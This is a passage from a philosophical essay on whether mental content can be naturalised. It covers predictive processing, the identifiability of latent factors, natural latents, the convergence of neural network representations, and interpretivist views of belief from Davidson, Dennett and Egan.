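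The best reply is that a prior can start out as a physical parameter. In the mouse detector, the prior is the unit's starting voltage. If a mouse is present only one time in ten, this voltage should be exactly one step lower than before, as if one sensor had already been silent. We can measure the voltage without saying that the unit expects anything. The voltage can also be badly set at first, as long as some process adjusts it.

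Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, explain how such an adjustment could happen without a teacher. In supervised learning, someone provides the correct label for each example. They point out that this cannot explain the origin of content, the same problem as with the teacher in Dretske's learning period. In unsupervised learning, a system learns from correlations in the input itself. In images of natural scenes, groups of pixels that form edges are much more common than random scatters. Edges also occur together in regular ways, so a system can pick out shapes and then objects. Each layer of a network can find regularities in the activity of the layer below, and the network learns to generate patterns like those it receives. After each round, the updated probability of a hypothesis becomes the prior for the next.

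So the priors, the connections and the learning rule can all be physical at the start. An engineer may have chosen the number of hidden units and the quantity the network should minimise, but the engineer's intentions are not part of the process. In an animal, natural selection could have determined these features instead.

According to Wu, this kind of reply, which reads predictive processing in purely formal terms, avoids the circle but no longer has anything to do with intentionality. That seems too strong, because a parameter could lack content at first and later contribute to a state that has it. But we still need to explain what turns the starting voltage into an expectation of mice, since it would be the same physical quantity in a device that detected mice, leaks or burglars. Reducing prediction error can't explain this, because all three devices do it. The explanation must come from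 the way the system's states correspond to its surroundings, or from the function of those states.

The philosopher Nicoletta Orlandi thinks that priors are only parameters. Kiefer and Hohwy report that she regards them as biases that incline the visual system towards certain results, and denies that they have accuracy conditions. On her view, regularities in natural scenes explain why we see what we do. If a pattern on the retina nearly always results from a single contour, the visual system comes to respond to it as a single contour, and we need not suppose that the system represents the regularity.

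Kiefer and Hohwy reply that Orlandi considers the parts separately, whereas the network of hypotheses represents as a whole. Even if no single prior is like a map, the network may be, because the dependencies among its states mirror those among events in the world. They also think her explanation is incomplete, because the fact that contours usually cause a retinal pattern does not explain how the brain comes to respond accordingly. In their view, the internal model explains this. Orlandi could accept such a mechanism but call its parts biases and detectors. The question is then whether the correspondence between the network and the world helps to explain the system's success, as in Shea's account of structural representation. If it does, individual priors can lack content of their own and still help to determine the content of the whole.

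Kiefer and Hohwy hold that a model primarily represents a hypothetical world, because people can reason about places that do not exist. In perception, they argue, we can compare this world with the real one. The content of each part of the model depends on its role inside the model. This accounts well for daydreams, but the same internal pattern could fit more than one hypothetical world, a problem that also affected definitions by inferential role.

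### The world or the next input

A system that can detect failed predictions without an outside judge may still detect only that it was wrong about its input. *Deep Predictive Learning* (2017) points out that in most generative models of the brain, a "prediction error" is a mismatch between the current input and the input that the model generates, not an error about the future, so "generative error" might be a better name.

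The mouse detector shows how much such a mismatch can differ from an error about the world. The table is drawn from 10,000 occasions, half of them with a mouse, and counts only those on which the sound and smell sensors are both active. On each of these, the system infers that there is a mouse and predicts that the warmth sensor will be active.

| | Warmth sensor active | Warmth sensor silent |
|---|---|---|
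| Mouse in the box | 3,645 | 405 |
| No mouse | 5 | 45 |

The prediction fails 450 times, and on 405 of those occasions there is a mouse. The system is wrong about the mouse 50 times, and its prediction fails on 45 of those. So a failed prediction is evidence against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is still true in nine out of ten cases where the prediction fails. If the system dropped a hypothesis whenever one pattern was incomplete, as in the salt example, it would give up 405 true hypotheses to get rid of 45 false ones.

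Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya could reply that real patterns have more elements and that a few may be missing. More evidence also helps. If the system took three further independent readings and all were silent, the odds would go from 9 to 1 in favour of a mouse to 81 to 1 against. This makes failed predictions a better test for misrepresentation, but they are still not the same thing as misrepresentation.

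Gładziejewski distinguishes misrepresentation from prediction error. On his definition, misrepresentation requires that the chosen hypothesis occupy a place in the model that does not correspond to the actual cause's place in the world, and that actions based on the hypothesis therefore fail to reduce prediction error effectively on average and in the long run. Someone who mistakes a tiger for a toy and tries to hug it will soon encounter large prediction errors. Gładziejewski calls prediction error only a "fallible sign" of misrepresentation, since an action can also fail because the brain has compared the predicted and actual sensory signals incorrectly. One also cannot tell from a large error whether the model is inaccurate or the brain has applied an accurate model to the wrong situation. The first is like using an outdated map, and the second is like misreading one's position on a good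 map. The brain can respond to the first by changing the model and to the second by changing only the current hypothesis.

This definition allows for errors about the world, but it relies on the correspondence between the model and its surroundings to do so. We need to know which cause each hypothesis corresponds to before we can say that the model has selected the wrong hypothesis, and the predictions alone do not determine this correspondence.

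Kiefer and Hohwy likewise distinguish misrepresentation that is accessible to the system from misrepresentation of the facts. Their measure of the accessible kind compares two probability distributions. The system's model implies certain probabilities for the hidden causes, given the input, but calculating them exactly may be too difficult, so the system uses an approximation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the approximation *q* is from the exact result *p*:

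$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{z} q(z) \log_2 \frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid x)}$$

Suppose that after two active sensors, the system's approximate probability for a mouse is 0.7, while its model implies 0.988. The divergence is about 1.04 bits; it would be 0 if the two agreed. But if there is no mouse, 0.7 is closer to the truth than 0.988, so reducing the divergence would make the system more wrong about the box. Kirchhoff and Robertson, in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, argue that the divergence measures information but is not a sufficient measure of representational content. The example supports them, because the calculation uses only probabilities within the system and would give the same result whatever the hidden variable stood for.

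Suppose, finally, that someone puts in the box a toy that squeaks, smells and gives off warmth exactly like a mouse. The predictions are no less accurate than usual, so the disjunction problem returns. The three sensors give no reason to say that the unit's high voltage means "mouse" rather than "something that affects the sensors in this way".

The case changes if the detector is part of an owl. An owl that catches the toy will still be hungry, and if it has stored a pattern that links eating a mouse with the end of hunger, it can detect the mistake. Internal tests can therefore check more about the world when they include the consequences of action. But a pattern about hunger would not distinguish mice from voles, which feed an owl just as well. The pattern also does not by itself explain why the end of hunger should matter more than the squeak in determining what the state is about. Teleosemantics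 explains this by holding that such states were selected because they helped feed owls.

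## Whether data single out one latent structure

The readings from the mouse box fitted two explanations equally well: a mouse that affects all three sensors, or wires that link them. With several hidden variables, the same data can also fit infinitely many models that disagree about what those variables are. This is a problem for any account that treats representations as inferred latent structure. If the data fit several models and a modeller chooses one by preference, the content of the system's states depends on the modeller's interpretation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the observed data determine its hidden variables, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering them.

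### Rotating the factors

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. The standard model is

$$x = \Lambda z + \varepsilon$$

where *x* is the list of measurements, *z* the list of factors and *ε* independent noise. The table of numbers Λ contains the "loadings", which give the strength of each factor's effect on each measurement. The factors are independent and Gaussian, which means that each follows a bell curve, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

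Suppose a camera takes three measurements of many flames, and the two factors are size and brightness. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

$$u_1 = \frac{\text{size} + \text{brightness}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{\text{brightness} - \text{size}}{\sqrt2}$$

The loadings change to match.

| Measurement | Size | Brightness | First new factor | Second new factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
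| Width | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Light at the centre | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Total light | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |

To find the covariance of two measurements, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. For width and total light, the original loadings give 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.48. The new ones give 0.57 × 0.85 − 0.57 × 0, which is also 0.48. The same holds for every pair, and for any rotation *R*, because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing:

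$$\Lambda z = (\Lambda R)(R^{\mathsf T} z)$$

The new factors also have the same distribution as the old ones, because rotating independent Gaussian factors with equal variance doesn't change their joint distribution. The two models therefore imply the same probability distribution over measurements, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.

The choice of factors affects what we take a state that tracks a single factor to represent. A state that tracks the first new factor, the sum of size and brightness, takes the same value for a large, dim flame as for a small, bright one. It is often wrong if it represents size, but right if it represents the sum. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's 1984 warning that investigators tend to name their factors and then imply that these have "a reality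 of their own".

In the passage this 2010 paper quotes, he adds that a latent variable is never more than what the observed variables and the model contain.

Everitt's conclusion is too strong for a system that has a model of its own. Some physical state of the system may vary with size alone and affect its behaviour accordingly, and an experimenter can discover this by intervening, as with the voltage in the mouse detector. The rotation shows only that a model's fit to the data does not determine which factors the system has. Something else must determine them, and it must not already involve content.

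### An impossibility theorem

The bell curve might seem to be the whole problem, since few distributions look the same from every direction. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it is not. In a "disentangled" representation, a change in one underlying factor, such as an object's size, changes just one number. Their theorem applies to any two or more independent factors *z* whose distribution has a density. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which *f(z)* has the same distribution as *z*, although almost everywhere

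$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

In other words, a small change in any old factor changes every new one.

Suppose a flame's size and brightness are independent and each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. We can convert each value to the corresponding point on a bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. A flame with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 becomes the pair 0.82 and 0.18. If only its brightness rises, to 0.9, both new numbers change, to 0.97 and 0.50. Yet the new numbers are also independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A method that learns only from images therefore cannot determine which pair generated them, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one pair is entangled with respect to the other.

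*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with unlimited data. But the theorem concerns arbitrary data, and the processes that generate real data may have structure that favours some solutions over others.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods of the time, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting point. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels.

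Computing the scores required a list of the true factors. In these experiments, the list had a basis in how the images were made, because those factors had varied from image to image. A photograph of a street comes with no such list, and anyone who supplies one has already decided what the representation should be about.

### What restores uniqueness

Further assumptions can exclude the rotated factors, such as the assumption that the factors are independent but not Gaussian. Suppose each flame is either large (1) or small (−1) and either bright (1) or dim (−1), and all four combinations are equally common. The rotated factors are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. If the first is 1.41, the flame is large and bright, so the second must be 0, but if the first is 0, the second must be 1.41 or −1.41. Requiring independence therefore rules out the rotation. Pierre Comon proved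 in 1994 that a linear mixture of independent sources determines those sources, apart from their order, sign and scale, if at most one is Gaussian. Locatello and colleagues note that there is generally no such result for nonlinear mixtures.

Independence and the shape of a distribution are facts about frequencies, so this remedy does not rely on content. It guarantees a unique answer, but that answer need not be size and brightness. If larger flames tend to be brighter, the independent factors will be some other combination of the two.

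Time order can help even when the factors are Gaussian. Suppose a flame's size drifts slowly while its brightness flickers, so that the correlation between one moment and the next is 0.9 for size and 0.1 for brightness. Size at one moment is unrelated to brightness at the next. But the covariance between the first rotated factor now and the second a moment later is

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.9}{2} = -0.4$$

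Only the original factors change independently, so a learner that looks for independently changing factors will find them. "Before" and "after" are physical terms, and the learner needs only some lasting trace of earlier inputs. The remedy fails if the two factors change at the same rate, because the covariance is then 0.

Interventions are harder to describe without content. Putting a dark filter in front of the flame changes its brightness but not its size, whereas it changes both rotated factors. If we assume each kind of action changes as few factors as possible, the filter is evidence that size and brightness are the factors. But opening a gas tap may make the flame larger and brighter by equal amounts, which changes only the first rotated factor. A system that can use only the tap would therefore arrive at different factors from one that can use only the filter. Counting something as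 an intervention only if it acts on size alone or brightness alone would be circular. We can instead list the movements the system can make, which is a fact about its body.

The last remedy is to prefer the simplest model. In the table of loadings, the original factors have two zeros and the rotated ones have one, so a preference for zeros selects size and brightness. If the camera took two more measurements that depended equally on both factors, as total light does, the rotated factors would have three zeros and would be selected instead. Which model is simplest therefore depends on the instruments, or on an animal's senses, and on what we count. If a theorist counts symbols in her own notation, the result still depends on her preferences, but a brain with limited resources for connections has a bias toward simplicity that does not depend on her.

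*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) observes that most recent methods for aligning networks or extracting concepts from them implicitly assume that learning inverts the process that generated the data. Methods based on dictionary learning assume instead that the underlying representations are sparse, with only a few elements active at once, and neither assumption follows from the data.

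Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, examined how training itself can select a representation. One of their theorems concerns an autoencoder whose final step is linear. If *h* is its internal representation and *W* the final step, then for any invertible map *A*,

$$W h = (W A^{-1})(A h)$$

The network can therefore stretch or rotate its representation without reconstructing the input less accurately, so the training procedure, rather than the goal of accurate reconstruction, determines *A*. A second theorem covers two learners with different "contrastive" objectives, which train a model to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. The two learners' representations put the distances between inputs in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. Tests on these simple models confirmed the main predictions, but several of those predictions failed in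 trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

A training procedure is a physical process, so it can select a structure without anyone interpreting it. But content that depends on the procedure will not be the same for every system that learns from the same data.

### Pasts that predict the same future

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues developed, starts from prediction instead of separate factors. It groups past observations by the futures they predict. Two pasts *p* and *p′* belong to the same "causal state" if, for every possible future,

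$$P(\text{future} \mid p) = P(\text{future} \mid p')$$

Suppose a lamp either flashes or stays dark each second, and its flashes always come in pairs. After a dark second or a completed pair, the chance of a flash is 1/2. After the first flash of a pair, a second is certain. The lamp has two causal states, and the latest observation does not always show which one it is in. The sequences "dark, flash" and "dark, flash, flash" both end in a flash, but another flash is certain only after the first sequence.

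Causal states are unique except for their labels. A summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past cannot merge two pasts with different futures, because that would make some of its predictions worse. It can draw further distinctions, such as how many pairs of flashes there have been, but these do not improve its predictions. So every summary that predicts this well determines the causal state, and the smallest one contains no other information.

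The definition uses only observations and probabilities, so it needs no interpreter, but it depends on what counts as an observation. For example, a sensor that registers only whether the lamp flashed at least once in the past minute would give different states. An animal's sense organs determine what counts as an observation, but a theorist who chose the observations because they concerned flashes would be choosing part of the content. The name "causal state" can mislead, because the definition does not require the states to correspond to causes in the world.

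Causal states do not solve the problem of rotation either. If past measurements reveal a flame's size and brightness exactly, and both affect what happens next, the causal state is the combination of the two. This combination can be written in terms of size and brightness or in terms of the rotated factors, so the state is unique but there is more than one way to divide it into parts. A unique state may be enough for a theory of how a system tracks its surroundings, and researchers have looked for closely related states inside transformers, the networks behind most language models. But a theory of thought must also pick out the parts, since we can think about a flame's size without thinking about its brightness.

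### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one system's hidden variable is certain to be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different hidden variables to explain how these parts are related. A hidden variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

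1. Mediation: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
2. Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

In symbols,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate it precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the state of a distant one.

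The mouse in the box meets the first condition, because the sensors are independent once we know whether it is there. If each part is a single sensor, the mouse is far from meeting the second, because one sensor leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the mouse. With two groups of five such sensors, either group would leave only about 0.04 bits, so the mouse would be an approximate natural latent.

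Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any variable that mediates between the two parts determines any variable redundant across them. All the information the parts share must pass through the mediator, and a redundant variable consists only of shared information. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches. Whether heads or tails has the majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

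A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other. For the same reason, if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can compute it from whatever mediating variable Bob uses. The second theorem adds that no other kind of variable gives her this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his hidden variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice can compute her variable from each of these only if each part alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

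We can restate all this as a claim about probability distributions, without mentioning agents, so it does not presuppose content. It also gives a reason, which the factor model lacked, why very different systems might share a hidden variable. But the guarantee holds only if the two systems already make the same predictions about the two parts and a natural latent exists, which it may not. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either part alone.

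The theorems also treat two variables as equivalent if each determines the other. Size and brightness together determine the rotated factors and vice versa, so the theorems do not favour either pair. The choice of parts can decide between them. If the parts are a flame's width and height, size may be a natural latent, but the sum of size and brightness is not, because neither measurement reveals the brightness. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some division into parts, and they typically picture the parts as separate in space or time. The division introduces no content if the layout of the senses or the passage of time supplies it, but it does if we choose width and height because both are about size.

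Finally, the conditions concern only the distribution of the observations, so sensors wired together to imitate a mouse would yield the same natural latent as sensors that respond to a real mouse. Natural latents are also relative to an environment. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes this point about language models, which have mostly observed human-written text rather than the physical world.

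According to that post, alien visitors would probably acquire some of our concepts only after observing Earth through senses partly like ours.

### Do trained networks converge?

If something in the data or in training selects one structure, independently trained networks should end up alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the events that produce them are the reality.

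They describe a network's representation by its "kernel", which gives the similarity between the vectors for any two inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two networks by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both and calculating the share that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more like one another. Another test gave vision models images from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images.

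Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses may carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument nevertheless assumes that each sensor matches events to observations one to one, so no information is lost. It also objects that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection seems partly about wording, because networks could converge on a way of encoding the same statistics.

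Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question the measurements. Some similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and they rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs of inputs many times and recalculate the score. If τ is a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

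$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 and a maximum of 1 thus becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 1,024 pairs of images and captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used global measure, correlated with the language models' capability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

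The agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues infer that the models share broad categories, but they find no evidence of a shared finer structure.

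Shi and colleagues dispute parts of both analyses. They attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to a change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours lies within a shorter distance in a larger collection. They also argue that calibrating the highest score over all layers can remove a real trend, because the chance level for that score depends on the networks' effective dimension. In one family of language models, this calibration turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the networks, calibration did not change the trend's sign. Whether networks are converging globally is therefore still open.

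None of these measures could determine which factors a network uses. Rotating all of a network's vectors leaves the similarities between them unchanged, so a network with one unit for size and one for brightness would perfectly match a network with those factors rotated.

### Translation without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and two such models usually give the same text quite different vectors. Jha and colleagues trained a translator, vec2vec, on vectors from two models, each given a different set of a million short texts, so the translator never received both models' vectors for the same text.

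The method learns to map both models' vectors into a common space and out again. Training pushes the translated vectors to be indistinguishable from the target model's own, to return to the original vectors when translated back, and to keep their similarities to one another. The researchers tested it on new texts in batches of 8,192. Across 20 translation directions among five text models, the translated vector was closest to the correct one 82 to 100 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would almost never succeed.

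The method's training is unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs. In one test, removing any of its main parts cut accuracy from 91 per cent to 0. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 60 per cent for models built on different base networks. For translations into the vectors of CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, accuracy ranged from 0 to 35 per cent.

The requirement to preserve similarities assumes that the two spaces have roughly the same shape. The result is still informative, because the translator could not have found the right vectors so often if that assumption were false. The shared shape must also be irregular enough to fit in only one way, unlike the row of three place cells, which reads the same from either end. So the match is a discovery about these models, not the kind of match described in Newman's objection, which researchers can create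 by choosing a mapping.

### What the networks agree about

Two systems can agree even when both are wrong, or when nothing determines what either of them represents. For example, two mouse detectors with the same kinds of sensors may match perfectly, and both may respond to a toy mouse as they would to a real one. They agree to the same extent whether they both misrepresent the toy as a mouse or their states never meant "mouse" at all.

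For this reason, Landau and Keren think the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar and useful structures. They suggest asking instead what task a state helps a model perform and which later parts of the model use it.

Agreement can still be evidence that the structure does not depend on one modeller's preferences. This evidence is weaker when the systems have more in common, since networks with similar architectures and training data may agree because of what they share rather than because the world allows only one good description. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares networks that learn to predict the same environment. It reports evidence of convergence, but also limits that depend on architecture.

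In the tests with images and captions, part of the agreement about content comes from the people who wrote a caption for each image. Researchers use these pairs to decide which vectors should correspond. Shuffling the pairs would remove the apparent agreement without changing either network's internal states, so the score does not measure a property of the networks alone.

Vec2vec learns without such pairs, but its vectors are still connected to the world only through text. Jha and colleagues report that it preserves the meaning of "alveolar periostitis", a condition of the tooth socket that its training texts never mention. They test this by checking whether the translated vector for a patient's record lies close to the vector for the name of a disease. Both vectors come from text written by people who know about teeth.

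## Interpreters, deflation and unreduced content

Vec2vec's vectors are connected with teeth only through people who wrote about teeth, and it is still unclear what connects those people's own thoughts with teeth. Causes, functions and data all seem to leave some choice about what a state represents. A theorist can make that choice to suit her purposes, but then her definition relies on content. Some philosophers think that only such purposes could settle what a state represents, or that nobody needed a definition that doesn't rely on content.

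### Must aboutness be something else?

Fodor argued for such a definition by supposing that physicists will one day finish listing the basic properties of things, and that the list may include spin, charm and charge but not aboutness. He concluded that "if aboutness is real, it must be really something else."

Boghossian objects that this begs the question by assuming that a property is real only if it is identical with, or supervenes on, properties that physics recognises. He sees no obvious reason to believe this. One set of properties supervenes on another if two things can't differ in the first without differing in the second. Moral properties seem to supervene on non-moral ones, since someone who judges two acts morally different while admitting that they are otherwise alike has not grasped what moral words mean. But thinking about the concept of meaning does not reveal a similar link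 between meaning and physics.

Boghossian still sees a use for the definition. If thoughts supervene on physical facts, some arrangement of molecules guarantees the belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell, and it is puzzling how molecules could do that. The purpose of a definition in non-intentional terms would be to remove this puzzle by making the connection intelligible, rather than to prove that beliefs exist.

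Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, ask what would follow if intentionality could not be naturalised. Fodor had warned that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in human history. Stich and Laurence find no sense of "naturalise" in which failure would be both plausible and disastrous. If naturalising means giving necessary and sufficient conditions, we may well fail, but philosophers cannot give them for "pig" either, and that is no reason to doubt that pigs exist. If it means finding a hidden essence, as chemists did for water, nobody expects couches or famines to have one.

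One test is whether content supervenes on a thing's present internal state. Content probably fails this test, but so does being a genuine $100 bill, since a forger's perfect copy has the wrong history. A weaker test is whether content supervenes on all of a thing's non-intentional properties, including its location and history. Content passes this test simply because two things that shared all of these properties would be a single thing, and so could not differ in content.

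This seems right about whether beliefs exist. A term can refer to something even if nobody can define it, and leaving it undefined is not circular. But we know what makes a banknote genuine besides its paper and ink, whereas philosophers disagree about what the further facts are for belief. Someone who stops looking for them can still hold that beliefs exist, but this leaves Boghossian's puzzle unsolved.

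### The best interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett approached content through the way we attribute it. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in their writings the bold conjecture that there is no gap between the truth about what someone believes and desires and our best judgements about it. He illustrates this with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what a subject believes and desires.

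Davidson's interpreter meets a stranger whose language she doesn't know. He accepts a certain sentence when it rains and rejects it when it is dry. The sentence may mean "It is raining", but it may also mean "It is dry" if he is always wrong about the weather. Different combinations of meaning and belief can explain the same behavior, just as different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same walk to the fridge. Davidson therefore adds a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assigns beliefs that are mostly true and consistent, and this rules out the second reading.

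A belief also has many causes. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, "triangulation" between the subject and one or more interpreters determines which cause the belief is about. Suppose a child and her teacher look at the same horse and respond to each other's reactions. The pattern on each retina affects only one of them, but the horse is a common cause of both their reactions. This solves the problem of distance if we add that the nearest common cause counts, since the sun that lights the horse is also a common cause. Triangulation helps less with the disjunction problem, because at dusk both of them may mistake a cow for a horse.

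If the child's thought is about the horse only because the teacher takes it to be, the theory explains one person's content by another's. If the child also interprets the teacher, they resemble the two states that interpret each other, and nothing establishes that either has content. Davidson accepted this circularity. He held that thought and language depend on each other and that neither reduces to anything simpler. He also argued that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, which requires language. His view therefore denies beliefs to infants and animals, and it leaves unclear how the first thinkers arose.

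Even an ideal interpreter needs evidence, and the evidence may include content. If it includes which sentences a person accepts, for example, it includes attitudes towards those sentences. Byrne raises a further difficulty by imagining a puppeteer who controls a body that behaves like a thinker. An interpreter who sees only the behaviour will attribute beliefs to the body that it presumably lacks. If we tell her about the puppeteer's intentions, her evidence includes content. If she has to interpret the puppeteer first, she needs to know that he is not a puppet too. We could avoid this by telling her only whether the body's movements are caused from inside it, which is a physical fact.

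### Patterns that nobody has noticed

Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he called the "intentional stance". This seems to make belief depend on whoever does the predicting. He replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the patterns this strategy relies on exist whether or not anyone notices them. On his criterion, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

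Suppose a rat turns left or right at a fork 1,000 times. A complete list of its turns takes 1,000 bits. If it turns towards the place where it last saw food 950 times, and we have a record of where the food was, we can state that rule and list the 50 exceptions instead. Listing the exceptions takes about 280 bits beyond those needed to state the rule. The saving is a mathematical fact, and it would be the same if nobody had watched the rat.

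We can use this idea to remove the interpreter from the definition. Let an interpretation be a function *f* that assigns possible contents to a system's states, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Let its score measure how true and consistent the assigned beliefs are, and how well they fit the system's behaviour. Then a state *s* has the content that the highest-scoring function assigns:

$$\text{content}(s) = f^{*}(s), \qquad f^{*} = \arg\max_{f}\ \text{Score}(f)$$

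David Lewis took a similar approach in 1974. He asked how physical facts determine what a person believes, not how anyone could find out. No one has to carry out the interpretation, so the regress does not start.

Whether the definition is circular now depends on the score. Checking whether *f* assigns mostly true beliefs is not circular, because the answer depends on *f* and the world, not on what the states already mean. But truth, consistency and fit with behaviour can conflict, and different ways of weighing them may favour different interpretations. If the right weights are those that human interpreters use, the definition relies on interpreters. A short description also need not attribute beliefs. The rule for the rat works just as well if we replace "saw food" with "had food in front of its eyes". Dennett has a better case with people. Someone who intends to go to a concert may walk,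 drive or take a bus, and these journeys have so little in common physically that it is hard to summarise them without mentioning the intention.

Several interpretations may also have equally high scores. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the view that no way of determining what people mean and believe can be uniquely correct. Dennett accepted that no further fact would break such a tie. His reply can stop the regress of interpreters, but it gives up determinate content in these cases. The philosopher Robert Williams tries to preserve more determinacy. On his account, biological functions fix the contents of perceptions and intentions, and the best interpretation assigns beliefs and desires on that basis. This supplies a base clause, but it is a version of teleosemantics and has the same difficulty with the frog.

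### Egan's gloss

Egan gives up the search for a single correct assignment of content. On her deflationary account, the vehicles that cognitive scientists discover are real, and so is the causal organisation they describe as computing a mathematical function. Everyday content, such as "fly" or "edge", is a "gloss" that theorists add for their own purposes.

One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which the visual system smooths the pattern of light and measures how its intensity changes. The table gives a simplified version for a row of eight points, with the light unchanged beyond both ends. Each smoothed value *s* is half the light at that point plus a quarter of the light at each neighbour. The last row is

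$$c_i = s_{i-1} - 2s_i + s_{i+1}$$

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The sign of the result changes between points 4 and 5, where the light jumps. Nothing in the calculation concerns edges. If the numbers were the loudness of a sound at successive moments, the same calculation would find the moment when it became louder.

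Egan adds facts about the animal's normal environment, such as that jumps in light often occur at the edges of objects. She thinks these facts and the computation fully explain how the process helps the animal to see. A theorist who says that the state represents an edge can count it as mistaken when a shadow causes it, but one who says that it represents a jump in light cannot. Egan thinks the choice depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment may say that its state means "fly", while someone studying how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing".

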